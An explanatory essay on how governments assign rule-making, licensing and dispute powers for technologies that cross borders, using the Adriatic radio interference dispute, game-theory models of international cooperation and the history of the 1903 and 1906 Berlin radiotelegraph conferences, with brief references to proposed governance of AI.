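# International or national governing bodies for technologies that cross borders: radio, outer space and public trust in oversight of AI

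## What is being chosen when a technology gets a governing body?

A governing body is an organisation that makes, applies or supervises the rules for a technology. Most are national ministries or regulators, whose powers come from one country's law. An international body's members are states, and its powers come from an agreement among them. Governments govern radio, outer space and nuclear energy partly through international bodies, and they are now arguing over whether artificial intelligence (AI) needs one.

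A long dispute in the Adriatic shows why anyone would want such a body. Signals from Italian FM stations cross the sea and drown out Croatian stations along the coast and on the islands, especially in summer, when conditions help radio waves spread. In *Italian Interferences Still Causing Problems for TV and Radio Reception in Croatia* (2016), Croatia's communications regulator, HAKOM, counted 680 new complaints to Italy that year about radio and television, and 3,900 over eight years. Its engineers had identified the transmitters, but HAKOM had no power to order them off the air because they were in another country. The Italian authorities promised to act but repeatedly missed deadlines.

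Slovenia had the same trouble with Italian broadcasts, and in 2005 it complained to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for radio and telecommunications. The television dispute ended in 2016, after a new Italian government had changed laws and found money, according to Digital TV Europe's *Italy finally ends interference causing broadcasts* (2016). The FM dispute still comes before the Radio Regulations Board, which the ITU describes as a panel of twelve elected experts. The ITU's *Minutes of the 101st meeting of the Radio Regulations Board* (2026) record that by March 2026 Croatia had filed some 11,700 interference reports and saw no improvement, and that the Board "again strongly urged" Italy to stop the interference.

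The Board cannot fine anyone, but the European Commission can begin proceedings that end in fines. In November 2025 it sent Italy a formal notice under EU telecommunications law (European Commission, *November infringements package*, 2025). Italy then submitted an action plan. One member of the Board regretted that the plan had taken so long and had come only after pressure from the Commission. Switzerland, whose stations are also affected, is outside the EU, and the Commission's notice mentions only French, Croatian, Maltese and Slovenian territory.

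### What makes a technology transnational

A technology is transnational when its effects reach beyond any one government's authority. The Adriatic case is a spillover, an effect of one country's choice on people in another. The hardware itself matters little, since the same FM transmitter in the middle of a large country would not affect neighbouring countries, and a national regulator could deal with it alone.

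A technology can also become transnational by using a shared resource. Satellites need orbits and frequencies that no country owns, and governments register their claims with the ITU. The director of the ITU's radio bureau told the Board that one government had filed for 200,000 satellites at the end of 2025 and that another had promised even more. Most of these satellites may never be launched, but the bureau still has to process the filings. It was already taking 14 months to handle coordination requests that are supposed to take four, partly because it was short of staff. The fees that once discouraged such filings no longer deter rich operators.

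Operators can also choose which country to work from. In 1987 the Swiss authorities complained to the ITU about private stations in northern Italy that were using frequencies nobody had cleared with Switzerland. Some of these stations carried programmes and advertising meant for Swiss listeners. Such a station reaches its audience without answering to that audience's regulator, and a stricter Swiss law would only have given more stations a reason to move to Italy.

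Writers on AI, such as Schoemaker (2026) in *Past Debates Over Satellite Broadcasting Hold Lessons for Dialogues on AI*, look to radio and space for precedents because both technologies crossed borders early and governments had to build arrangements for them while the engineering was still changing. The comparison may mislead, because engineers can trace radio interference to a mast, whereas AI is largely intangible software and governments do not agree on its dangers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also records AI's intangibility and this disagreement as objections to comparing AI with nuclear energy.

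### Several choices under one name

FM radio across the Adriatic is governed both internationally and nationally, with different bodies handling different tasks. States wrote the rules together, in the ITU's Radio Regulations and a regional plan for FM frequencies. Italy licenses the stations, and Croatian engineers measure the interference. A panel of experts in Geneva hears the complaint, but the only body that can credibly threaten punishment is in Brussels and serves only EU members.

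Setting up governance for a technology means assigning at least five powers: writing the rules, licensing operators, inspecting them, settling disputes and running any facilities that countries share. Each can be held at a different level. In nuclear energy, states make their promises in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether they keep them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents this split as one of the strongest precedents for binding rules with inspection. In trade, panels at the World Trade Organization (WTO) judge whether a country has broken the rules, but the injured country must retaliate itself, within limits the panel allows. *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, by Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, describes this pairing of central judgment with enforcement by members and notes that most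 international organisations similarly leave punishment to their members.

Whoever writes the rules also decides what counts as a violation, and that decision is rarely a technical one. Most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were about where to draw the line between peaceful and dangerous uses, according to RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation of artificial intelligence*. States negotiated that line and adopted the instruments they could agree on, which were not always the most foolproof.

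Governments also have to start from an existing arrangement. *Theory before Policy*, a book chapter on the politics of communications markets, treats every such decision as a choice between that arrangement and a politically feasible alternative. The chapter adds that the choice of which body will hold a power also shapes what states will bargain over later. The Adriatic case seems to fit this, because once the Commission had taken it up, the argument moved from what the ITU's Board recommends to what EU law requires.

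### The main forms

Governments have used forms that range roughly from ones where a state gives up nothing to ones where it gives up a good deal.

1. Separate national rules. Each government legislates alone and owes the others nothing. Research on human embryos works this way: Britain licenses it and Germany forbids it.
2. Informal club. Governments agree on guidelines without a treaty and carry them out under their own laws, as the members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group do for exports of nuclear equipment.
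3. Treaty with national licensing. States accept common duties, but each authorises and supervises its own operators. Under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, as *Space AI* (2025) explains, a state is internationally responsible for its national activities in space, private companies' included.
4. Forum deciding by consensus. States meet regularly and adopt a text only if no member formally objects, as in the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space.
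5. Standing agency. A permanent staff acts between the meetings of its members. The IAEA, to which 178 of the UN's 193 member states belong, sends inspectors into nuclear plants.
6. Jointly owned operator. Countries own the facility together and run it as a service, as they did with Intelsat, which provided satellite links from the 1960s through the 1990s.

Delegation increases along this list. States delegate when they grant a defined power, such as making rules, inspecting or settling disputes, to a body that no single state controls. The body has only the powers it was granted, however serious the matter before it. In March 2026, for example, Iran sent the Radio Regulations Board two late documents about its satellite networks, and a member remarked that much of their content appeared to fall outside the Board's mandate. The Board deferred them to its next meeting.

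Some governments prefer informal organisations because they leave little room for delegation. *Informal organizations over time* (2024) counts this limit among their main advantages for member states and finds that governments are using them increasingly often. The study examines why member states nonetheless give these bodies more authority over time. Authority that starts small can grow, as it did at the IAEA. Its first safeguards, around 1960, covered only research reactors and small power reactors, but its inspections are now extensive and intrusive.

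The order of the list is approximate, and there are good reasons to distrust any single scale. A state that can block every decision in a consensus forum may keep more freedom than one that has signed a strict treaty. Koremenos and colleagues reject measures that rank institutions as "stronger" or "weaker" and compare them on five features: who belongs, which issues the institution covers, how far it centralises tasks, who controls it, and how easily its rules can change. Hooghe (2017) asks similar questions about each international organisation, including who sits on its bodies, how binding their decisions are, and how they handle disputes.

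A simpler distinction matters most in practice. Hooghe and Marks (2014), in *Delegation and pooling in international organizations*, use "delegation" for powers that states give to international agents, such as a secretariat, and "pooling" for states making decisions together in a collective body. They expect the two to have different causes. States delegate because cooperation among many members on many subjects takes a lot of work. Pooling raises the harder question of whether to give up the national veto. A government may be willing to let international staff keep the register of satellites but refuse to let other governments outvote it on what the register is for.

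Existing organisations usually combine several forms. The ITU, for example, has a standing staff and a treaty but leaves licensing to its members. *Cooperative Sovereignty on Mars* (2026) describes the ITU's separate sectors for radio, technical standards and assistance to developing countries. Whether radio is under "international control" therefore depends on which power is meant.

### Who can outvote whom

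When states make decisions jointly, the voting rule largely determines who benefits. The UN General Assembly gives each of its 193 members one vote, so the 97 least populous countries can form a simple majority while representing only a small fraction of the world's people. Large states have reason to dislike this rule, at least where the decisions bind them.

Weighted voting gives some members more votes than others. At the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, the larger economies, which supply the capital, hold larger shares of the votes. The threshold matters as much as the weights, because if a decision needs 85 per cent of the votes, a member with 16 per cent can block it alone. Each permanent member of the UN Security Council can do the same with an outright veto. Such privileges are hard to remove. Koremenos and colleagues give the example of Germany and Japan, which have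 never managed to reverse the decision of 1944–45 that left them without permanent seats, despite their economic weight since.

Under a consensus rule, members do not vote, and a text passes if none of them formally objects. This is a weaker requirement than unanimity, since a government can dislike a text and stay silent. Every state has the same formal power to block, but that power is probably worth more to a state that can manage without an agreement. A small state that objects alone irritates all the others and may later need their help on something else.

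Formal votes only partly determine outcomes. *Theory before Policy* argues that powerful countries usually set the agenda and that no alternative to the existing arrangement can succeed without their consent. Smaller countries use voting rules to gain bargaining power and international meetings to put their case to voters in larger countries, and they can win this way. But strong states can also move an issue to another organization. The World Intellectual Property Organization was the obvious body to handle intellectual property, but the countries that generate most patents moved the issue to the WTO, which offered better means of enforcement. If a body's rules let weak states outvote strong ones, the strong states may stop using it.

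### Support, trust and legitimacy

Governments choose the form of a governing body, but the people it governs also have opinions about it, and three kinds are easy to confuse. Support is people's approval, expressed in a survey, of a proposed rule or level of authority. Trust is the expectation that a particular body would act competently and in the public's interest. Legitimacy is people's belief that a body has the right to make rules for them.

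A person can support international oversight but have little trust in the body that provides it. A listener on a Croatian island, for example, might gladly give an international panel the power to shut down foreign transmitters but, after 11,700 reports without result, expect nothing from the existing panel. A poll that asked only about the proposal would miss this lack of trust, and someone reading it might read support for the proposal as confidence in the ITU.

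An Italian station owner answering the same survey may think the engineers in Geneva competent and fair, and still deny that they or the Commission have any right to close a station that holds an Italian licence. Something close to this argument has reached Italian politics. In 2026, RedTech, a radio trade publication, reported on a parliamentary question to the responsible minister about which transmission sites were supposed to be at fault, what technical and legal assessments the ministry had made, and how the government meant to protect a radio sector operating under licences the government itself had issued. Better measurements might answer the first two points. The last is about who has the right to decide, and an owner who rejects that right can accept every measurement and still refuse to switch off.

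## When do countries gain by deciding together?

If Italy and Croatia followed the same rule on interference, Croatian listeners would gain. But a common rule also has a drawback, because countries seldom want the same thing. The economist Wallace Oates set out this trade-off in 1972, for local and central government within one country. Under his decentralisation theorem, if a service has no spillovers and is no cheaper to provide on a large scale, total welfare is at least as high when each district gets the amount its residents want as when every district gets the same amount. When there are spillovers, giving every district the same amount can produce higher total welfare.

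Alesina, Angeloni and Etro apply the argument to countries in *International Unions* (2005). They model a union as a group of countries that adopt one policy by majority vote, on a matter where each member's choice affects the others. Members gain because the common policy takes these spillovers into account, but they also lose because it doesn't exactly match what any of them wants. The countries that join are therefore those that want similar policies, and the union can be larger when the spillovers are larger.

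### A worked example

Suppose two neighbouring countries must each decide how strictly to limit stray signals from their transmitters. Country i chooses strictness xᵢ and gets bᵢ·xᵢ − xᵢ²/2 from its own rule. The benefit, bᵢ·xᵢ, grows steadily with strictness, while the cost, xᵢ²/2, grows faster and faster. Each country also gets a spillover of s for each unit of its neighbour's strictness. The gap between b₁ and b₂ measures how far the two countries disagree.

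A government deciding alone ignores its rule's effect on the neighbour and sets xᵢ = bᵢ. If both must follow a uniform rule, total welfare is highest when that rule equals the mean of b₁ and b₂, plus s. Total welfare under this rule exceeds total welfare under separate rules by s² minus the square of half the gap between b₁ and b₂. The uniform rule is therefore better exactly when s exceeds half the gap.

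A treaty can also give each country a different duty, xᵢ = bᵢ + s. Total welfare is then always higher than under separate rules by s², the gain from taking the spillover into account. It is higher than under the uniform rule by the square of half the gap between b₁ and b₂, which is the welfare lost by giving different countries the same duty. With b₁ = 4 and b₂ = 8, total welfare is as follows.

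| Spillover (s) | Separate rules | Uniform rule | Different duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 36 | 40 |
| 1 | 52 | 49 | 53 |
| 2 | 64 | 64 | 68 |
| 3 | 76 | 81 | 85 |

The top row is Oates's case. At s = 3 the uniform rule gives the two countries a higher total than separate rules, 81 against 76, but the laxer country loses. That country, with b = 4, gets 32 under separate rules and 22.5 under the uniform one, while the stricter country goes from 44 to 58.5. No uniform rule of any strictness would satisfy the laxer country, because it could get at most 24.5 from one, and it already benefits from its neighbour's strictness without having to match it. The stricter country would have to pay it at least 9.5 to sign, and could pay up to 14.5 without ending up worse off.

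Alesina and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming that only members of the union receive the spillovers. They add that relaxing this assumption would not essentially change their results, but it makes a considerable difference in the example. If the laxer country lost the benefit of its neighbour's rule by staying out, it would get only 8 alone, so it would join for 22.5. A club can exclude outsiders from a shared market or a satellite service, but it cannot easily exclude them from cleaner air or a quieter radio band.

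### Why treaties are so often uniform

Different duties do better than either alternative in the example, and at s = 3 both countries gain 4.5 from them without any side payment. But setting these duties requires knowing b₁ and b₂. Alesina and colleagues note that outsiders cannot verify a country's preferences, and governments have reason to misstate them. If the laxer country claims that its b is 1, the treaty assigns it a strictness of 4, which it would have chosen anyway. It then gets 41 instead of the 36.5 it would get by reporting truthfully, and the stricter country gets 39.5, less than it had with no treaty.

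A subsidy can avoid this problem. If each country received 3 for every unit of strictness, both would choose the right levels, 7 and 11, without anyone having to find out what each country wanted. Alesina and colleagues study a subsidy like this, modelled on the European Union's matching grants for regional investment. It can produce the best possible outcome, but the members vote on its size and choose the right one only if the country in the middle wants roughly what the average country wants.

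A minimum standard that countries may exceed is simpler. In the model, only the strictest countries might oppose it, though they would seem to benefit most. The majority knows that these countries will exceed the minimum voluntarily, so it votes for a minimum below the uniform rule it would otherwise have chosen.

Negotiation costs also favour uniform terms. Thompson and Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, start from a founder, usually a powerful state or a small group, that must compensate others for joining. If three governments would join for 1, 2 and 9, a single offer open to all has to be 9 each, or 27 in total, while three separate deals cost 12. The separate deals require three negotiations instead of one, so they are cheaper unless each negotiation costs more than 7.5. The founder might also leave out the most reluctant government and pay the other two 2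 each. Separate deals become harder to arrange as the number of countries grows, because a hundred states dealing in pairs would need 4,950 negotiations. Mixed arrangements are common as a result. The nuclear non-proliferation regime, for example, combines one treaty for all with security guarantees that the United States gives to particular allies.

The scope of an international body's powers affects which countries join it. Alesina and colleagues compare a union that leaves its future powers open with one whose members first vote on a list of policies to centralise. When the powers are open, the majority later centralises everything, and countries that foresee this stay out. The union with a fixed list is at least as large, and most of its members prefer it. A government's fear that an agency will expand its powers may therefore be justified, and a narrow mandate may attract states that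 a broad one would deter.

### Agreeing on a rule

Stein (1982), in *Coordination and collaboration*, argues that what a common body should do depends on why separate decisions turn out badly, so spillovers alone do not settle the question. When separate decisions turn out well, governments need no joint arrangement. In other cases they leave one side content and the other aggrieved, and the content side has no reason to stop deciding alone, as Stein explains in *Why Nations Cooperate* (1990), which reprints the article.

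The Adriatic dispute looks like that last case, since Italy seems to have little to gain from Croatian restraint. Pollution that flows downstream creates the same problem. In a study summarised by Koremenos and colleagues, Ronald Mitchell and Patricia Keilbach find that upstream polluters have no incentive to join an agreement unless it also covers something they want. Strong victims tend to use threats, while weak ones tend to offer rewards. Croatia alone is probably a weak victim, which may be why the Commission's power to start proceedings mattered so much.

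Two situations give all sides a reason to decide jointly. The first is a coordination problem, in which everyone gains by following the same rule but may disagree about which one. Suppose two countries, West and East, must each adopt technical standard P or Q. Equipment works across the border only if they choose the same one, and each prefers the standard its own firms already use. West's payoff comes first in each cell.

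| | East adopts P | East adopts Q |
|---|---|---|
| **West adopts P** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **West adopts Q** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Once both have adopted P, East would still have preferred Q, but switching alone would cut its payoff from 2 to 0. Stein calls such an arrangement self-enforcing because leaving itself causes an immediate loss, even if nobody retaliates. Without an agreement, the two can easily choose different standards. In the equilibrium where each side guesses at the other's choice, they match only 48 per cent of the time and each has an expected payoff of 1.2. Either country would do better by accepting the standard it likes less, which would give it 2.

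A body for this purpose can be modest. Governments need a forum where they can agree on P or Q and a register where everyone can see what they agreed, but they have little need for inspectors.

Splitting the difference may not help, however, when half of what a country wants is worth much less to it than half the value of the whole, as when a blend of two standards works worse than either (Urpelainen 2009, *All or Nothing*). In Urpelainen's example, getting everything is worth 1 to a country, but an equal division is worth only a quarter to each side. Both would rather toss a coin for everything, which is worth a half to each on average. Urpelainen uses this preference to explain arbitration between states. Governments ask a tribunal to name a winner because they prefer an even chance of winning outright to a bad compromise.

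Countries can also agree early, before their national rules become difficult to change. Urpelainen compares two parts of the OECD's work on chemical testing. The United States and Europe agreed to accept each other's test data but failed to agree on how companies should notify the authorities of new chemicals. He attributes the difference to how entrenched incompatible national systems already were.

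### Keeping to a rule

In a collaboration problem, all sides gain from mutual restraint, but each gains more by cheating while the others comply. The treaty that gives the two countries different duties creates this temptation. At s = 3, it requires the laxer country to set a level of 7 and the stricter one a level of 11, and each can cheat by quietly returning to the level it prefers. The laxer country's payoff is listed first.

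| | Stricter country complies (11) | Stricter country cheats (8) |
|---|---|---|
| **Laxer country complies (7)** | 36.5, 48.5 | 27.5, 53 |
| **Laxer country cheats (4)** | 41, 39.5 | 32, 44 |

Each country gets 4.5 more by cheating, whatever the other does. But if both cheat, they are back at 32 and 44, and both are worse off than under the treaty. This situation is called the prisoners' dilemma.

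Governments have more reason to comply when they deal with each other year after year, because cheating may end the treaty. Suppose that a government gains 4.5 a year by cheating until its partner notices, and that the treaty then collapses for good, after which the government loses 4.5 a year. If it discounts the future by 10 per cent a year, it will comply if it expects to be caught within six or seven years. If it discounts by 50 per cent, perhaps because it expects to lose the next election, it will comply only if it expects to be caught within a year or so. Inspections encourage compliance by shortening this delay, and penalties do so by increasing the loss that follows.

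Stein concludes that collaboration needs formal ways to detect cheating and secure compliance, and that bodies for collaboration are therefore more institutionalised than bodies for coordination. In the early 1990s, the political scientist Lisa Martin applied the same approach to the design of multilateral institutions and to economic sanctions. Sanctions are a collaboration problem because each country would like to keep trading while the others stop. Koremenos and colleagues cite Martin's finding that international organisations help to sustain sanctions, partly because governments do not want to risk the other benefits they get from the organisation. A body can therefore discourage cheating without any power to punish, if its members value those other benefits enough.

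Stein classed international radio conventions, air traffic rules and product standards as coordination, and arms limits and the agreement among coffee exporters as collaboration. Radio is only partly a coordination problem. Two neighbouring countries both lose if their stations drown each other out, but a station can also raise its power to win listeners across the border at its neighbour's expense, and no agreement on frequencies removes that temptation.

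### A long future cuts both ways

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, objects to sorting problems into one game or the other. Almost any agreement can take several forms, and governments prefer different ones. They must therefore bargain over the terms first and then enforce them, so most cases contain both games, one after the other.

His model has two possible deals. Both sides prefer either deal to none, but they disagree about which is better, so each holds out, hoping the other will give in. While they wait, neither gets the benefits of an agreement. Once one side concedes, they play a repeated prisoners' dilemma under the chosen deal.

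Earlier theorists argued that governments cooperate more easily when they expect to deal with each other for a long time, because future losses deter cheating. Fearon agrees that a long future helps to enforce agreements, but argues that it also delays them, because both sides hold out for the better deal when the winner will enjoy it for longer. In one of his examples, the better deal is worth 20 per cent more than the other. If leaders discount the future by 10 per cent a year, the average delay in the slowest equilibrium is a year, and they reach agreement within a year about 63 per cent of the time. If they discount it by 2 per cent, the same formula gives an average delay of five years.

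The result depends partly on the assumption that only two deals are possible. If governments can propose any division they like and know each other's position, the standard models predict immediate agreement. If they are unsure how badly the other side needs a deal, theory allows either immediate agreement or delay, and a government may again hold out to prove that it can do without one. Fearon therefore predicts long stalemates only in some cases.

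In the negotiations that have been studied, disagreement over terms seems to be a bigger obstacle than fear of cheating. Robert Putnam and Nicholas Bayne, whom Fearon quotes, found little sign that fear of cheating hampered the economic negotiations at the 1978 Bonn summit, and other case studies find governments stuck on who should make the concession. But Fearon points out that this evidence is biased, because governments that expect an agreement to be unenforceable sign something vague or do not negotiate at all. Studies of serious negotiations will therefore find few where cheating was the main obstacle, even if fear of cheating prevented many other agreements.

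### Predictions about design

Koremenos and colleagues try to turn this theory into testable claims. They assume that governments design institutions on purpose, value future gains enough to cooperate, must spend resources to negotiate, and dislike risk. They draw sixteen conjectures from these assumptions. Each links one feature of a problem to one feature of the institution, all else equal.

| If governments face more of this | they should choose |
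|---|---|
| Temptation to cheat | fewer members, more issues, more central tasks |
| Disagreement over who gets what | more members, more issues, more flexible terms |
| Countries involved | more issues, more central tasks, less control for each member, less flexible terms |
| Inequality in what members contribute | more unequal control |
| Uncertainty about what others are doing | more central tasks |
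| Uncertainty about what others want | stricter entry conditions |
| Uncertainty about the consequences of any policy | more central tasks, more power for each member to block, more flexible terms |

Some of the reasons come from game theory. Governments that cannot see whether others are cheating should want a central body to collect and interpret the information. At the WTO, for instance, a member needs authorisation before it retaliates, so nobody mistakes the retaliation for a new violation. Strict entry conditions test a government's intentions, because one that means to break the rules will not give up much to join.

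Flexible terms address Fearon's problem. If governments bargain hard because a deal will last, they can make it shorter. The Antarctic Treaty has no expiry date, but for its first thirty years its members could change it only unanimously, and after that any of them could press for renegotiation under majority rule. By then they knew much better how the treaty worked and whom it favoured. Renegotiation takes more effort with many members, though. Agreements on commodities such as coffee, with about forty countries, come up for renegotiation much less often than monetary agreements among seven.

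The conjectures can also conflict. Where countries are tempted to cheat and also disagree over shares, membership should, according to the table, be both smaller and larger. Koremenos and colleagues suggest using membership to deal with cheating and adding issues to settle the shares, so that a country that loses on one point gains on another. This is sensible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because a scholar with seven causes and five features to choose from can explain nearly any institution after the event. The predictions are informative only if somebody measures the temptation to cheat, or the disagreement, before looking at what governments built.

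### Why governments try an old body first

In their 2013 book on institutional choice in global commerce, Joseph Jupille, Walter Mattli and Duncan Snidal rank governments' options from least to most difficult and risky: use the existing body, switch to another existing one, change one, or create a new one. They assume that officials have limited time and foresight and look for something good enough, so officials try a harder option only when the easier ones have plainly failed. Creating a new organisation is the last resort because it takes the most negotiation and nobody can be sure how it will work.

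Koremenos and colleagues had earlier described a similar sequence. Governments facing something new, such as trade in cloned human organs, would first ask whether they need an international institution, since national laws or tacit understandings may be enough. They would then see whether an existing institution could take the matter on, and only then consider a new one. The countries that moved intellectual property to the WTO were selecting among institutions. The WTO itself came from changing an older trade agreement, GATT, through long rounds of negotiation. GATT's regular meetings gave governments a place to plan its successor.

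The lack of a dedicated agency is weak evidence that governments see no common problem, because they may have given the problem to a body that already had offices and staff. Similarly, a new agency may show only that the existing ones could not take on any more.

### Is it really power, or habit?

Many scholars doubt the account so far, which treats the choice of a governing body as problem-solving. *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (Krasner, 1982) lists power, norms, custom and knowledge alongside self-interest as sources of international arrangements. On this view, strong states get the rules they want, and the rules then persist because officials are used to them. *Global Communications and National Power* (Krasner, 1991) attributes outcomes in communications to the distribution of national power.

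The coordination table shows why this objection is hard to dismiss. Standards P and Q both yield a total of 5, so the choice between them has to rest on something other than efficiency. In Fearon's model, that can be power. He calls a state powerful on an issue if it loses little by going without an agreement, and finds that such a state can hold out longer and tends to get the deal it prefers. Power may also determine whether the laxer country in the worked example gets its 9.5 for accepting a uniform rule or has to sign without it.

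Power explains less well why strong states want joint rules at all. *Theory before Policy* argues that knowing a state is powerful does not tell us whether it will seek multilateral cooperation or a coercive empire. A dominant state can even help the others by pushing through one standard when they all want a common one but cannot agree which. Koremenos and colleagues add that governments would hardly spend years fighting over the design of institutions that merely reflected power.

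A better test is whether an arrangement outlasts the dominance of the state that led its creation. Keohane, in *After Hegemony* (1984), grants that American dominance was often important, even crucial, in creating the economic arrangements that followed the Second World War, but argues that such arrangements need not decay when the dominant state declines. If other members maintain them because they are useful, then efficiency explains why they survive, even though power explains how they began.

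Institutions would also survive if governments kept them out of habit, and the case for rational design is weakest here. Koremenos and colleagues reply that institutions evolve through deliberate choices, as governments change what no longer suits them or turn to other institutions. But a body may also last because replacing it would be more trouble than keeping it. In the coordination table, suppose two countries settled on P long ago and a new standard would now be better for both, giving each 4. Even if neither is cheating, they will stay with P because neither can move first without losing its whole payoff.

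## How did radio come under an international union?

The first international dispute about radio was more about competition than interference. Around 1900, radio was mainly used to send Morse code between ships and the shore, and Guglielmo Marconi's company led the field. The company made the equipment and ran many of the coast stations, where it refused to exchange messages with ships that carried a rival's set. Shipowners therefore had good reason to buy from Marconi, and each sale gave other owners more reason to do the same.

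Prince Henry of Prussia, the German emperor's brother, ran into this policy on his way home from a visit to the United States. *The International Preliminary Conference to Formulate Regulations Governing Wireless Telegraphy* (Waterbury, 1903) recounts that the prince sailed out on a German ship with Marconi equipment and returned on one with German equipment. Near the Isle of Wight, a Marconi station answered the second ship but refused to take a message after learning whose equipment it carried. The emperor called a conference. Besides this grievance, Germany had an industry to promote, since its main radio makers had just combined into Telefunken, which supplied the German navy, army and post office.

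Marconi's company had the largest network and gained when rival systems could not connect to it. Governments therefore had to decide whether to take away a private firm's existing advantage, not just agree on a standard.

### Berlin, 1903

Nine delegations met in Berlin from 4 to 13 August 1903. Germany proposed that coast stations accept messages from any ship, whatever its equipment. The historian George Codding, in an extract that the ITU reproduces, reads the proposal as an attack on the Marconi company, and the minutes support this reading. In *Preliminary Conference at Berlin on Wireless Telegraphy*, the German chairman names the company and complains about its contract with Lloyd's, the London insurance market. Lloyd's signal stations had agreed to use only Marconi equipment and to ignore ships with any other.

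J. C. Lamb of the British Post Office replied that his government had no power to agree. The Post Office's monopoly ended at the limit of territorial waters, and companies needed no licence to build a radio station in Britain, so the government could not impose the duty as a licence condition. Parliament would have to pass a law, and Lamb thought it would be hard to pass one that harmed firms operating under the existing rules. If the duty was imposed anyway, he wanted those firms to be compensated, for example through a higher charge on messages from ships with other equipment.

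Italy had promised Marconi to keep the details of his installations secret. Its delegates also raised the technical objection that a receiver built for one system picked up the others unreliably. Lieutenant Luigi Solari proposed adopting a single system for the time being. He said he had no fixed preference but had received more than 2,000 words on Marconi apparatus from 4,000 kilometres away and doubted that any other could do as well. A colleague suggested that an international commission judge which systems were good enough to qualify.

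The French delegate, Bordelongue, thought such a commission an unnecessary complication, because nobody had a standard apparatus to compare the others against and governments had every reason to choose good equipment. In answer to the complaint that regulation was premature, he said that few firms had much to lose yet, and that the longer governments waited, the more interests a rule would harm.

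Seven delegations signed draft principles that included the German proposal. Britain and Italy attached reservations. The United States signed, but General Adolphus Greely, who led its delegation, advised against requiring ships to exchange messages with each other on the high seas, because nobody could enforce such a rule.

### Berlin, 1906

The full conference opened three years later, after Britain and France had asked for more time, Russia and Japan had gone to war, and Britain had asked for another delay. Parliament had removed Lamb's legal difficulty in 1904 by giving the Post Office control over radio within the United Kingdom. The government's agreements with Marconi were now the main obstacle.

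The American ambassador in Berlin, who led his country's delegation, described the bargaining in his report to Washington, *Ambassador Tower to the Secretary of State* (Tower, 1906). Britain had the vote on the duty to communicate, Article 3 of the draft, postponed until the end. The Americans feared that amendments to other articles would make Article 3 meaningless before then, and declared that they could not consider a convention without it. They also had evidence against the objection that different systems could not work together. The US Navy was using eight systems on its ships and coast stations, and after three years of experiments it was satisfied that they could work together. So the incompatibility that shipowners met at sea came largely from contracts, and governments could remove it by changing the rules.

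Article 3 passed unaltered, but Britain got an exception that let a government exempt particular coast stations if it opened others in the same area that would serve every ship. Eighteen governments immediately declared that they would not use this right. Britain also sought again a surcharge on messages from rival equipment and lost heavily. Howeth (1963), in *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy*, argues that the British lost much of their following on the next question because of this defeat.

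The Americans, who in 1903 had thought a rule requiring ships to answer each other unenforceable, now demanded one. Admiral Manney, one of their delegates, explained why in a report quoted by Howeth. A steamer with Marconi equipment had refused information to a government vessel searching for a derelict, and a Marconi station had jammed another government vessel that was trying to report storm damage. At first no other delegation supported the proposal, and the chief British delegate promised to "fight us tooth and nail". When support grew, Britain offered to accept the rule only for messages about saving life and property. The Americans refused to narrow it and won the vote, and Britain came close to walking out.

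The conference kept Britain in the treaty by moving the rule into a separate agreement. Twenty-seven governments, counting Austria and Hungary separately, signed the main convention on 3 November 1906, and 21 of them also signed the separate agreement. (Later ITU pages give 29 or 30 countries for the conference, but the treaty lists 27.) Italy signed the convention on condition that it would not ratify until its contracts with Marconi ran out or it could renegotiate them. The opponents joined a weaker version of the treaty and could accept the rest later by sending a notice. The UK Treaty Series' *International Radiotelegraphic Convention* (1909) dates Britain's ratification to 30 June 1908, the day before the convention took effect.

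The convention did much less about interference than about communication. Stations had to avoid disturbing others "as far as possible", because engineers could not yet promise more. The service regulations, a technical annex with the same legal force, assigned two wavelengths, 300 and 600 metres, to public traffic between ship and shore. Every station had to give absolute priority to calls from ships in distress. According to the ITU's *International Radiotelegraph Conference (Berlin, 1906)*, the conference also adopted SOS as the distress signal and required ship stations to hold a government licence.

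Governments kept much of their independence. Naval and military stations had to follow only the rules on distress and interference. Disputes went to arbitration only if both sides agreed, and any government could leave with a year's notice.

### A bureau that already existed

The convention called for an international bureau to collect and publish information about stations and to circulate proposals for changing the rules. Governments gave this work to the existing bureau in Bern that served the International Telegraph Union, which European states had founded in 1865 to run telegraph lines across their borders. The choice fits a pattern in which governments try an existing body before building another. It also made practical sense, because a message from a ship usually finished its journey on a telegraph wire, so telegraph clerks already had to count its words and divide the charges. The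 radio convention also applied ten articles of the 1875 telegraph treaty to radio.

The bureau had no power to give orders. Decisions stayed with conferences of governments, which disagreed about how to allocate votes. Britain wanted extra votes for its colonies, and the Americans warned that they would then claim more for their own territories. The compromise gave each country one vote but let later conferences admit colonies as voters, with a limit of six votes for any one government. Everton (1991), in *International Management of the Radio Spectrum*, treats these colonial votes as a way for imperial powers to keep their hold on the organisation. The 1932 conference cut them to one extra vote for each imperial power, an arrangement that lasted until 1973.

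### Why the United States came late

The United States had never joined the telegraph union. Private companies owned the American telegraphs, while the European members mostly ran their own, and the union's treaty covered the lines' charges and daily operation. Greely had reminded the 1903 conference that American law did not require government approval of telegraph charges, so his government could not approve coast stations' charges either.

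Howeth attributes the Americans' success in Berlin to their government's independence. It owned no telegraphs and had no contract with Marconi, so it could argue for whatever rule it thought best. That independence was a disadvantage at home, because the firms that the treaty would bind could lobby the Senate, which had to approve it.

The Senate's Committee on Foreign Relations began hearings on the treaty in January 1908. John Griggs, a former Attorney General and by then president of the American Marconi company, argued that the duty to communicate took the company's property for its rivals' use without compensation. The company saw the treaty as a forced partnership to which Marconi contributed everything and the German manufacturers nothing. An American rival, the National Electric Signaling Company, also objected, saying that detailed rules would limit inventors to what the poorest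 equipment could do. Another rival, United Wireless, supported the treaty.

Officials from the army, navy and commerce department replied that a treaty countries could leave with a year's notice would hardly trap anyone. They added that waiting for the technology to settle would mean waiting indefinitely, since nobody could predict when it would next change. Their arguments were probably stronger, but the committee shelved the treaty anyway. Howeth attributes this to the election year, when Republican senators did not want to antagonise business any further.

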